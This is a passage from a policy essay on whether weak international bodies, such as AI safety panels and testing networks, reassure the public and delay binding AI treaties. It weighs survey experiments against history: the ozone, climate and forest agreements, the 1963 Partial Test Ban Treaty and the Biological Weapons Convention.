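The study also found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. If a modest body convinced them that the risk was lower, their support might fall. But people who worry about AI differ in many other ways from those who don't, so this pattern cannot show whether a person who became less worried would support regulation less.

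A poll in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) seems at first to show that modest measures lower support for strong ones. The institute, which advocates AI safety rules, found that 57 per cent of American voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was building them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was building them under safety standards, 38 per cent chose the ban. The wording of the ban was the same both times.

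But this can happen without anyone becoming less worried. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least will choose the ban over no rules and standards over the ban without changing her mind. The carbon tax experiments largely avoid this problem because respondents could adopt both policies or decided on each one separately. The standards in the poll would also be mandatory, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to a forum or a voluntary test. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65 per cent chose required review and 22 per cent chose voluntary review.

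Americans also seem sceptical of what AI companies propose. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that only about 9 per cent thought the industry's proposals for AI rules were meant mainly to protect the public. A company's pledge is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks it is self-serving. People might trust a UN panel or a government institute more, which would make it more useful but could also make it more reassuring.

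The effects of trust are hard to predict. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies tended to be less supportive of both softer and stronger regulation, while people who trusted the government tended to be more supportive of both. On that evidence, a testing institute could weaken support for regulation by making companies look responsible, or strengthen it by making governments look competent. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between support for regulation and trust in either technology firms or government.

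A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read nothing, an accurate account of the UN's scientific panel, or the same account plus a clear statement that the panel cannot restrict any AI system. They could then ask participants how well controlled they think AI is and whether governments should adopt a binding treaty. Asking beforehand how much participants know about AI policy would show whether Floridi is right that informed and uninformed people react differently. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

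### From survey answers to delayed treaties

Even a well-run experiment of this kind would probably overstate how many people a modest body reassures. Every respondent in a treatment group hears about the body, but many voters never hear of a testing network. If learning about a body lowers a person's support for stronger measures by 10 points but only one voter in ten learns about it, average support falls by 1 point. Officials and campaigners know about these bodies, so the results for people with policy experience may matter more than those for the public.

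Experiments also usually measure opinion soon after people read a short description, or *vignette*. Outside a survey, campaigners can attack a weak measure as inadequate, and news of an accident can undo any reassurance it gave. But reassurance may build up over years of summits and reports, which a single vignette would miss. A short survey also cannot capture a movement's slow decline, such as that of the anti-nuclear movement after governments agreed to limit weapons tests.

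The measures in these experiments were mostly domestic and often private. Unlike a national law on plastic bottles, a binding AI treaty would need rival governments to agree. People may think such a treaty is impossible until they see American and Chinese officials meet. A modest body could therefore raise support by making the treaty look achievable, much as Walmart's efforts seemed to make regulation look easier to pass. No experiment has tested this, and a body whose meetings end in deadlock might have the opposite effect.

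A fall in support also matters only if it changes what governments do. If 61 per cent of voters support a tax and a nudge reduces that to 43 per cent, the tax loses its majority. A fall from 90 to 72 per cent is just as large but may make no difference.

The conflicting results imply very different delays in the model from the previous section, in which *r* is the fraction by which reassurance cuts the monthly chance of sufficient political demand. The estimates here rest on the crude assumptions that this chance falls in proportion to average public support and that demand would otherwise take 48 months to arrive on average. In the first carbon tax experiment, support fell from 70 to 55 per cent, which makes *r* about 0.21 and adds about 13 months. When Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide test, support fell by slightly less than 2 points. A 2-point fall from an assumed starting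 level of 50 makes *r* 0.04 and adds 2 months, so a body would have to save only a little preparation time to make up for the harm. Where weak measures raise support, as in the Walmart experiment, reassurance would cause no delay.

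## Whether weak environmental agreements grow stronger: ozone, climate and forests

Survey experiments cannot follow a treaty over decades, so only history can show what happens to weak agreements. Ozone, climate and forests are useful to compare because in each case governments began with an agreement that set no binding limits.

| | Ozone | Climate | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | Vienna Convention, 1985 | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | Forest Principles, 1992 |
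| First binding limits | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | None |
| What followed | London amendments, 1990, and many later ones | Copenhagen Accord, 2009; Paris Agreement, 2015 | UN Forum on Forests, 2000; a voluntary instrument, 2007 |

Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing one group of chemicals, while stopping climate change means replacing most of the world's energy supply. Because the problems were so different to begin with, the outcomes alone are limited evidence about the effect of a weak start. Better evidence comes from what had changed when governments tightened the rules, and from the reasons they gave when they refused.

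### Ozone: a weak convention and a quick protocol

In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and public attention faded even though industry still used CFCs for many other purposes. The ban may have given false reassurance, but scientists' estimates of future ozone loss also fell in the early 1980s, which gave people some reason to worry less.

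In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and share information, but they could not agree on limits. The United States and its allies wanted a ban on spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. The governments asked the UN Environment Programme to restart the talks, aiming for a protocol in 1987.

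The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In London in June 1990, its members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

The convention gave negotiators a schedule, a forum and a legal text they could attach a protocol to, which probably saved them some months. But it did not settle the dispute that had blocked limits in 1985, so something else must have changed governments' positions.

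New science was part of the reason the ozone agreements grew stronger. Two months after the Vienna Convention was signed, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers were still arguing about the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and firm evidence that CFCs were responsible came soon afterwards. The science therefore explains the London phase-out better than it explains Montreal's first limits, although the reported ozone loss must have made the Montreal negotiators more anxious.

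Substitutes for CFCs also mattered, but accounts differ on whether they came before or after the treaty. According to Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, American producers responded quickly to the evidence against CFCs by developing acceptable substitutes. Powerful firms such as DuPont then had a reason to lobby for a treaty, which helped the United States lead the negotiations. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a working paper on hundreds of environmental treaties, says that some of the same firms lobbied against the treaty, developed profitable substitutes once it restricted CFCs, and by the early 1990s were campaigning for tighter limits that would expand their market.

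Whether the substitutes or the binding treaty came first matters for the argument about modest bodies. If the substitutes came first, they changed industry's interests and made the treaty possible. If the treaty came first, its initial limits changed those interests and made the next limits easier to pass. Both may be partly true, since a firm can begin research because it expects a rule but build factories only once the rule exists. In either case, the Vienna Convention did not change what firms wanted.

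The protocol also contained two provisions that the convention lacked. It bars members from importing ozone-depleting substances from non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. It also allows a two-thirds majority of members to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers. The decision binds even those who voted against it, so a reluctant government cannot stay on the old terms, as it usually can under a treaty. The working paper counts 19 amendments between 1990 and 2018, and 151 new member states since the protocol took effect in 1989.

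The ozone case gives defenders of standing bodies some support. The Vienna Convention did not noticeably reassure anyone into inaction, and governments built on it within three years. But it did only the preparatory work, and its timing was lucky. If the scientific news had been reassuring and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals had been expensive, governments might still be only exchanging research under the convention.

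### Climate: binding limits that did not last

The climate convention also led to binding limits fairly quickly. In 1992, rich countries accepted a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. At the first conference of the convention's members, in Berlin in 1995, governments decided this aim was inadequate and agreed to negotiate binding targets. Two years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012.

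Formally, this is the path that supporters of framework conventions hope for, but it failed because the United States would not take part and other countries could easily leave. In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or impose limits on rich countries without also imposing them on developing ones. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified the protocol but announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, when its emissions were far above its target.

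The senators objected to the cost and to the advantage that competitors such as China would gain. If the 1992 convention had falsely reassured them, we would expect them to have argued that it already had the problem under control, but they did not. The convention may have reassured some voters, but the unanimous vote suggests that American leaders had stronger reasons to refuse.

Oppenheimer (2021), a Princeton climate scientist who earlier worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, considers some domestic political consensus necessary to reduce *free-riding*, in which a country benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. This fits the Kyoto Protocol well, because a government without support at home cannot deliver the cuts its negotiators promise.

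Meanwhile, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew from under 23 billion tonnes in 1992 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Rowan (2019), in *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, noted that roughly half of all human carbon dioxide emissions had occurred in the previous thirty years, when governments already knew that the gas affects the climate. The treaties failed to control emissions, but this rise doesn't show that they delayed stronger action.

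### Copenhagen: a mask that fooled few people

Governments had set the December 2009 Copenhagen conference as their deadline for agreeing on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. About a month before it, leaders meeting in Singapore, including President Obama, backed a Danish plan to settle for a political agreement in Copenhagen and leave a binding treaty until later. In Copenhagen, the leaders of a few dozen countries negotiated a short accord. Several other governments objected, so the full conference "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it.

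Dimitrov calls the accord an empty institution. He says delegations could see that the treaty talks were failing and prepared a document to hide the failure.

The Singapore meeting supports Dimitrov's claim that governments planned for a lesser result before the conference began. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because the leaders announced the change of plan openly. If delegations did mean the accord to hide a failure, it did so badly, since newspapers and campaigners around the world called the conference a failure and scholars still do. The public therefore received much the same signal as if the talks had collapsed, and Dimitrov expects that signal to keep up the pressure on governments.

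The accord also set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to submit their own emissions targets, and included a pledge by rich countries to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Rich countries reached that sum in 2022, two years late, according to the OECD. Later agreements kept all three elements, and the Paris Agreement relies on targets that countries choose themselves.

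*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, written soon after Copenhagen by the American climate policy institute C2ES, takes a more hopeful view of such small steps. It argues that few international regimes start out complete, and that most become broader and deeper as governments gain confidence in one another and in the regime itself. After Copenhagen, the climate regime did become broader, since nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but national targets lost the binding force they had under Kyoto.

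It's hard to blame the accord for the lack of a binding treaty in the years that followed. In 2010 the US Senate abandoned a domestic climate bill, and without it the American government could hardly have promised deep cuts abroad. Large developing countries, including China and India, also resisted binding targets. Dimitrov may be right about the delegations' motives, but the delay he attributes to the mask is more simply explained by what the biggest emitters were willing to accept.

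### Paris and the charge that climate summits are theatre

Many critics regard the yearly climate summits as theatre. Greenspan Bell (2014) compares them to the film *Groundhog Day*, whose hero relives the same day until he learns from his mistakes. She complains that each summit ends with another agreement to negotiate a long list of issues.

In *COP27*, an article on the 2022 summit in Egypt, Jacques makes a more detailed case and goes further than Dimitrov, calling the Paris Agreement "an empty institution, par excellence". Under the agreement, governments must submit a target every five years, but they have no international legal duty to meet it. Each new target must be a "progression" beyond the last. Jacques points out that even a tiny improvement would satisfy this wording, and that a required percentage cut would be harder to evade.

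Jacques's best example of a decoy concerns *loss and damage*, meaning climate harm that communities cannot adapt to. Poorer countries had long asked for money to deal with it. In 2013 governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism, which was supposed to improve knowledge, dialogue and technical support but had no compensation fund. Jacques writes that it avoided paying for losses "while making it look like the issue was being addressed".

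If the mechanism was a decoy, it did not distract the countries that wanted the money. They kept demanding a fund, and Jacques describes their delegates in Egypt as deeply angry. Governments agreed to create one at the end of that summit, nine years after Warsaw, once the European Union gave way. Rich countries' fear of an open-ended bill explains the delay better than false reassurance does, although the mechanism may have given them something to cite while they refused. Jacques doubts that the fund will amount to much, because the decision left out who would pay and how much.

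Defenders of the Paris process reply that it has lowered expected warming. When governments adopted the agreement in 2015, forecasts of warming this century were around 3 to 3.5°C. In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges, and about 2.8°C under existing policies. Even 2.8°C would spare people a great deal of harm compared with the earlier forecasts.

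Part of this improvement rests on promises that governments have not yet kept. Jacques cites a 2022 UN assessment that already put warming at about 2.5°C if governments kept their commitments, yet those commitments implied 2030 emissions 10.6 per cent higher than in 2010. Pledges to cut emissions also depend on who is in office. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, and the UN Environment Programme had warned that this would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement.

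It is also unclear how much credit the 2015 Paris Agreement deserves. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper, largely because of subsidies and mass production that began before 2015. Governments might have adopted much of this technology without the agreement. But its common cycle of targets may have encouraged governments to plan for these technologies sooner, and investors may have taken the agreement as a sign of where policy was heading.

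It is also unclear how much blame the summits deserve. Critics who call them theatre show that they produce much more celebration than emission cuts, but not that people would have demanded and won a stricter treaty without them. The summits have hardly pacified climate activists. The youth movement that grew after 2018 held large protests outside the summits, and it regularly cites the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal when criticising governments. That gives the leverage argument some support, at least in countries where people can protest freely.

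Cost and the conflicting interests it created therefore explain most of the climate delay. Reassurance may have contributed among people who heard little beyond the closing speeches, but neither side has measured this effect.

### Forests: a body that governments kept weak

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments failed to agree on a forest treaty and instead adopted a non-legally binding statement of Forest Principles. From 1995 to 2000 they discussed forests in two temporary UN bodies. Canada was the leading supporter of a treaty, while the United States and Brazil were among its opponents. In 2000 the negotiators settled on the UN Forum on Forests, which is open to every UN member.

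The Forum remains the best example of what Dimitrov calls an empty institution. It can hold discussions, adopt resolutions and invite countries to report on their forests, but it may not set binding limits on logging or land clearance, run programmes to carry out forest policy, or punish anyone. Governments created it because supporters of a treaty wanted something to show for years of work and opponents could accept a body with no power over them.

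The Forum's founders left room for a stronger agreement by agreeing to consider, within five years, whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework on forests. At the review, countries had the same disagreement as before, and in 2007 they adopted another non-binding instrument. A 2017 strategic plan contains six goals, including increasing the world's forest area by 3 per cent by 2030, but countries decide for themselves what to contribute. After more than 25 years, the Forum has more documents and goals but still cannot require any country to protect its forests.

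Forest agreements stayed weak mostly because governments had little interest in strengthening them. CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer above every other country, so each government had a direct reason to restrain the others. Forests lie within national borders, and governments with large forests have treated decisions about them as a matter of sovereignty. Clearing a forest harms the global climate and wildlife, but the country that clears it gets most of the timber, farmland and tax revenue. A treaty would have required such countries to give up income, and rich countries were unwilling to offer enough money in return.

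The Forum may still have helped governments to deflect demands for a treaty, as Dimitrov says, but campaigners kept pressing for forest protection outside it, through companies and legislatures. After the failure in Rio, they helped to found the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests. Others pressed importing countries to act. In 2023 the European Union adopted a law that bars companies from selling beef, soy, palm oil, wood and several other products from recently deforested land, though it has since postponed the law's application twice.

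Of the three cases, forests are the clearest evidence against the idea that a standing body will gradually grow stronger. The Forum had staff, meetings and regular reviews for decades, but the governments that opposed binding rules in 2000 had little reason to change their minds. The case is less useful for measuring harm, because a forest treaty had already failed once before the Forum existed, and nobody has identified a government that was ready to drop its opposition but then used the Forum as an excuse not to.

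### Whether agreements that start shallow usually deepen

Three cases can't show how weak agreements usually develop, but Downs compared a larger number. He was testing a theory he calls *transformationalist*. Its supporters believe that governments come to want more cooperation by taking part in it, because they learn about the problem and talk to one another. They therefore recommend that a new institution admit nearly everyone, ask little at first, decide almost unanimously and avoid coercion. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI has much the same design.

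Downs and his colleagues started with fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and had been signed by the United States. Fourteen had all the features that transformationalists recommend. Another seven had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more countries. The researchers estimated each agreement's depth by comparing members' behaviour when they signed with later published accounts of what the agreement had changed.

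The median transformational agreement achieved significantly less than the median agreement that began small and strict, and nearly a third of the transformational ones appeared to have achieved nothing. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Membership of the small, strict agreements also grew, by 308 per cent on average. This is less dramatic than it sounds, since going from five members to twenty is an increase of 300 per cent, but it is evidence against the fear that strict rules permanently deter new members.

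Downs published these results in 1998, and a fuller article with Danish and Barsoom followed in 2000. He called the measure of depth "admittedly crude". It assumes that, without the agreement, conditions would have stayed as they were at signing, so it credits the agreement with improvements that new technology would have brought anyway. Selection is an equally serious problem, because governments that form a small, strict group probably already cared more about the issue, and harder issues may be left to large, weak forums. The comparison therefore shows that shallow agreements seldom catch up with strict ones, but not that the members of the fourteen shallow agreements could have had strict ones instead.

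His argument about delay concerns the time willing governments lose while waiting for reluctant ones, not false reassurance. He asks what would have happened if France and Germany had begun European integration with a weak agreement that Britain found unthreatening, instead of going ahead without Britain. Integration might have been much slower, even if everyone knew how weak the agreement was. The same could happen with AI if governments that are ready for binding limits spend years seeking consensus in a universal forum.

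Yet Downs also warned that the small club works only if it can achieve something substantial without the countries outside it, which is doubtful in areas such as security. This is an obstacle for AI, because a strict agreement among European countries would leave out the American and Chinese developers.

The working paper on trade provisions suggests that agreements can also grow through the restrictions they impose. Among the 647 environmental agreements it covers, concluded between 1945 and 2015, those that restrict economic activity tended to gain more amendments and members. Firms that benefit from the restrictions, such as sellers of cleaner products, lobby for further rules. Businesses in non-member countries may also press their governments to join so that they can keep trading. Both happened under the Montreal Protocol, although some researchers doubt that its trade rules attracted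 many members.

The paper also cites an earlier study which found that agreements with a collective body and an amendment procedure are more likely to be amended. This supports the case for standing bodies, but the paper treats these features as allowing agreements to grow stronger, not as causing it. Counting amendments also ignores how much each one matters, because a minor technical change counts as much as a ban. If the theory is right, most AI bodies lack what makes agreements grow stronger, because a panel that writes reports restricts nobody and so creates no firms that would profit from stricter rules.

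Ambitious goals do not seem to make up for this. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) examined nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, like the temperature goals in Paris. They sorted the agreements into 73 *regime complexes*, or groups of treaties on related subjects, and found such goals in eight. They counted a policy change only if governments set up a way of measuring progress and adopted costly policies that they would probably not have adopted otherwise.

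The goals could have influenced policy in only two of the eight cases, European acid rain and the ozone layer. Even there, they seem mainly to have encouraged governments that already wanted to act, and perhaps to have won over a few more. Reluctant governments acted for other reasons, such as new scientific results, changes in domestic politics, or inducements and pressure from other states. Benveniste and colleagues deliberately separated the effect of goals from that of negotiating forums and monitoring, so their result is a warning about bold declarations more than about standing bodies. An AI summit communiqué with a striking target would probably change little by itself.

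Rowan asks why governments have created more than sixty climate institutions outside the UN process since the early 1990s. He argues that governments join them for opposite reasons. *Deepeners* think cooperation is moving too slowly and join to advance it. *Fragmenters* fear it is moving too fast, towards costly obligations, and join to undermine it. In his thesis, he expects deepeners to choose institutions that build capacity and fragmenters to choose ones that focus on negotiation.

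Rowan (2021), in *Does Institutional Proliferation Undermine Cooperation?*, tested this on 63 climate institutions and the emissions targets that countries submitted for the Paris Agreement. Countries that belonged to institutions designed to help with implementation tended to set more ambitious targets, but membership of climate institutions in general was unrelated to ambition. The first result may again reflect selection, since a government that already plans deep cuts has the most use for help making them.

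Rowan's distinction complicates the usual debate because the same weak forum can be a first step for some members and an obstacle for others. A government that joins a network to learn how to test AI models may be preparing for stronger rules, while one that joins every negotiating forum and asks each to wait for the others may be trying to prevent such rules. A list of signatories would not show which of these a government is doing.

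## Whether arms control agreements bred complacency: test bans, germ weapons and inspections in Iraq

Few records show what the public believed during the decades of climate and forest talks, but pollsters, campaigners and historians noted how people reacted when governments signed arms control treaties. These agreements were stronger on paper than today's AI bodies. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention imposed legal bans, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors into nuclear plants. But all of them controlled much less than a newspaper reader might have supposed.

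### The 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground

On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests but could not agree on how to check for cheating. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

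The table adds up the yearly counts from Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, which include the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Nuclear explosions | 1945–1963 | 1964–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water, by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 457 | 0 |
| In the atmosphere, by France and China, which did not sign | 4 | 69 |
| Underground, by all countries | 141 | 1,387 |
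| Total | 602 | 1,456 |

The three signatories kept their promise, and the air became much cleaner as a result. But they went on developing weapons by testing underground. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. Fedchenko's figures are 229 tests after and 153 before.

That comparison makes the treaty look worse than it was. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* records that all three countries paused testing from November 1958 to September 1961, so the earlier American figure is unusually low. The Soviet total fell from 138 to 75 between the same two periods.

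Still, the treaty did not slow American weapons development much, partly because President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win over the military chiefs and doubtful senators. Senate approval depended on this promise to continue testing, which campaigners for a full ban wanted to stop.

### How far the treaty explains the decline of protest

Boyer, a historian at the University of Wisconsin, asked why Americans who had so feared nuclear war stopped talking about it soon after the treaty. They had good reason to worry in the 1950s. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, which can cause bone cancer, began to appear in wheat and milk. In 1960 thousands attended a New York rally organised by the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the most important group campaigning against tests.

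The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose national conferences had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in spring 1964 after only 25 came. Both superpowers kept building more capable weapons, so their arsenals gave people no reason to worry less.

Boyer puts the arms control treaties first among his causes because they gave "the appearance of progress". His most telling evidence is a manifesto from Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which became the leading radical student group of the decade. SDS wrote it soon after the test ban was announced, and cited the treaty and other "first-step efforts" as signs that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. SDS concluded that officials would manage the nuclear danger, and it turned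 to other issues.

These students followed politics closely and distrusted the government, yet they inferred from a partial treaty that somebody was handling the problem. Critics of weak AI bodies fear the same inference. The students' reaction also counts against Floridi's expectation that well-informed people will see through such measures. They did have some grounds for their view, however, because the treaty was binding and the signatories obeyed it.

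Boyer's other causes make it hard to say how much of the decline the treaty caused. One is that the danger became less immediate. Once tests moved underground, television had no mushroom clouds to show and parents had less reason to worry about fallout in milk. The treaty brought about this change too, but without deceiving anyone. It removed the part of the problem people could see and feel, and campaigners against the arms race lost supporters who had mainly cared about fallout. An AI agreement that dealt only with a visible harm, such as faked sexual images, could weaken demand for limits on powerful models in the same way.

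The risk of war had probably also fallen, so some of the reassurance was justified. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and Boyer accepts that people had a rational basis for being less afraid, even as the arsenals grew.

Two more of his causes had little to do with the treaty. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity and medical wonders, which improved the atom's image. Strategists persuaded many people that huge arsenals would prevent war, because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. They debated the details in technical language that few outsiders could follow.

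Finally, the Vietnam War gave activists something more urgent to oppose. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was the ninth item on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. In 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

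But the major American escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union collapsed, so the war better explains why the movement stayed weak than why it first declined sharply. Some activists did switch earlier. Boyer describes a student group at Wisconsin, founded to oppose nuclear testing, that abandoned the issue in autumn 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

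The movement also had internal problems. In 1960, after a senator claimed that communists had infiltrated SANE, its leaders barred communists from membership and lost their student branch. Many younger activists came to see the older campaign as timid and undemocratic. SDS organisers who went into poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

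Boyer does not estimate how much each cause contributed, and his evidence would not allow it. The treaty, the thaw in relations and the end of visible testing all came within about a year of one another. His two main poll figures, taken six years apart, are too far apart to separate the treaty's effect from that of the Cuban crisis or Vietnam.

Outside the United States, Easter marches against nuclear weapons drew about 200,000 people in 1962 and half a million in 1964, after the treaty, by one estimate. Resistance declined from the mid-1960s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the decline partly to exhaustion and partly to a belief that the treaty and better relations had ended the nuclear crisis.

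The treaty probably reduced political demand for nuclear disarmament, and it is the clearest example of this effect in the history of arms control. But several other causes also reduced that demand, and the treaty did so partly by solving a real problem.

### Thirty-three years to a comprehensive ban

A drop in demand for stronger action would have delayed that action only if leaders would otherwise have responded to the demand. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, five years after the test ban, and obliged most countries never to acquire nuclear weapons. A treaty banning all nuclear tests took until 1996. It is still not in force because nine key states have not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

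The 1963 treaty lists ending all tests as a goal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation goes further and says the treaty bound nuclear-armed states to work on a fuller ban, but the text sets no deadline or penalty for failing to reach one. In January 1991, the treaty's members met to consider an amendment that would have extended it to underground tests. Most were in favour, but the treaty gave its three original signatories a veto, and the American and British governments opposed the change. Governments eventually had to negotiate a separate treaty.

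Defenders of small first steps can point to a group of government seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976, between the two bans, to design and test a system for sharing seismic data. The group had no power to stop a test, and for most of that time governments were not seriously negotiating a ban. But when talks began in January 1994, much of the technical work on monitoring was already done, and negotiators finished the treaty in under three years.

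The monitoring network was operating provisionally even though the treaty was not in force. It detected North Korea's test in September 2017, when 41 of its 50 main seismic stations were contributing data. An AI body that developed reliable ways of checking on data centres could similarly prepare for a treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it, and many of those countries wanted something in return. The members extended it indefinitely and also agreed to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996. By then the Cold War was over and both Russia and the United States had stopped testing, so the deadline probably hastened an agreement that had already become possible.

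Boyer wrote that "much time had been lost" by the late 1970s. Later events cast some doubt on how much of that time was lost because of public apathy. Mass protest returned in the early 1980s, and as many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982. The Reagan administration still decided that summer not to resume talks on a comprehensive test ban. If such a large movement could not bring about a ban, a smaller one might not have done so in the 1970s.

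However, earlier presidents might have been easier to persuade, and public demand can also matter in smaller ways. In August 1969 the Senate narrowly approved a new system for shooting down missiles. According to Boyer, the debate mostly involved strategists, a few columnists and a small group of arms control specialists. A stronger movement could have changed the result, even if it could not have secured a test ban.

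### A germ weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up its germ weapons in 1969, when President Nixon decided they were of little military use. That made a convention without inspections easier to accept. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention, then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

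In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet germ weapons programme was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The convention didn't fully reassure Western officials. The American government voiced its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but no government made a formal complaint to the Security Council. The public gave germ weapons little thought, so the convention can hardly have ended a mass movement, as the test ban may have done. The convention's main fault was that it let the Soviet Union present itself as law-abiding while giving up almost nothing.

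A ban without checks can thus help a country hide its cheating even when few people are falsely reassured. But the Soviet programme began decades before the convention. Without the convention, the Soviet Union would probably have had the same weapons, and other governments would have had no treaty to accuse it of breaking.

From 1995, members of the convention tried to negotiate a protocol that would add the missing checks. After more than six years, they had a 218-page draft that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept some visits to them. When talks resumed in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part were willing to use the draft as the basis for a final decision, but the United States then rejected it.

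### What American officials said about false security

International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the official US objections to the protocol. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations on 25 July that it would not improve anyone's ability to check compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

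Mahley explained that almost any biological laboratory of some size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites. Inspectors could visit only a few of them, and most visits would be in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

Another official, Edward Lacey, had described the underlying difficulty to Congress two weeks earlier. He said that a serious chemical weapons programme needs many tons of material, while a comparable biological one needs only pounds, which a country could make in an ordinary building (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). The convention also permits peaceful work with the same organisms, so inspectors would have to judge the scientists' intentions.

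Mahley argued that the protocol would have few benefits and serious drawbacks, not that it would make people feel safer than they were. He came closest to the second argument when he warned that visits could "misdirect world attention into non-productive channels", but that was a complaint about wasted effort. His case would have been just as strong if everyone had fully understood the protocol's limits.

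Four months later, a more senior official made the argument about false confidence. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the convention's review conference on 19 November that the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor" while "lulling us into a false sense of security". International Information Programs' *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact* (2001) contains the full speech. American officials made this argument only after announcing their decision on other grounds. It may have influenced them earlier, but the July statement does not show that.

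Bolton weakened his own claim by saying that many governments which publicly criticised the American decision had privately called the draft "flawed" or only "better than nothing". The protocol was unlikely to falsely reassure officials who were already saying this. It might have reassured voters who knew nothing of its weaknesses, but Bolton offered no evidence about them.

Supporters of the protocol thought that imperfect checks would still help. James Leonard, a former American ambassador for disarmament, told the July hearing that completing it would make the country safer despite its flaws, according to a summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Visits can make a weapon harder to hide even if they aren't certain to find it. That benefit might have been small, given how few sites inspectors could visit, and it was much less than Bolton claimed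 the protocol promised.

### The same argument can oppose any stronger regime

The American government argued that weak inspections create false security, but it did not want strong ones either. Mahley said that his colleagues had examined the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. They also thought that more intrusive inspections would put more secrets at risk. If he was right, neither a stricter nor a milder protocol would have satisfied the United States.

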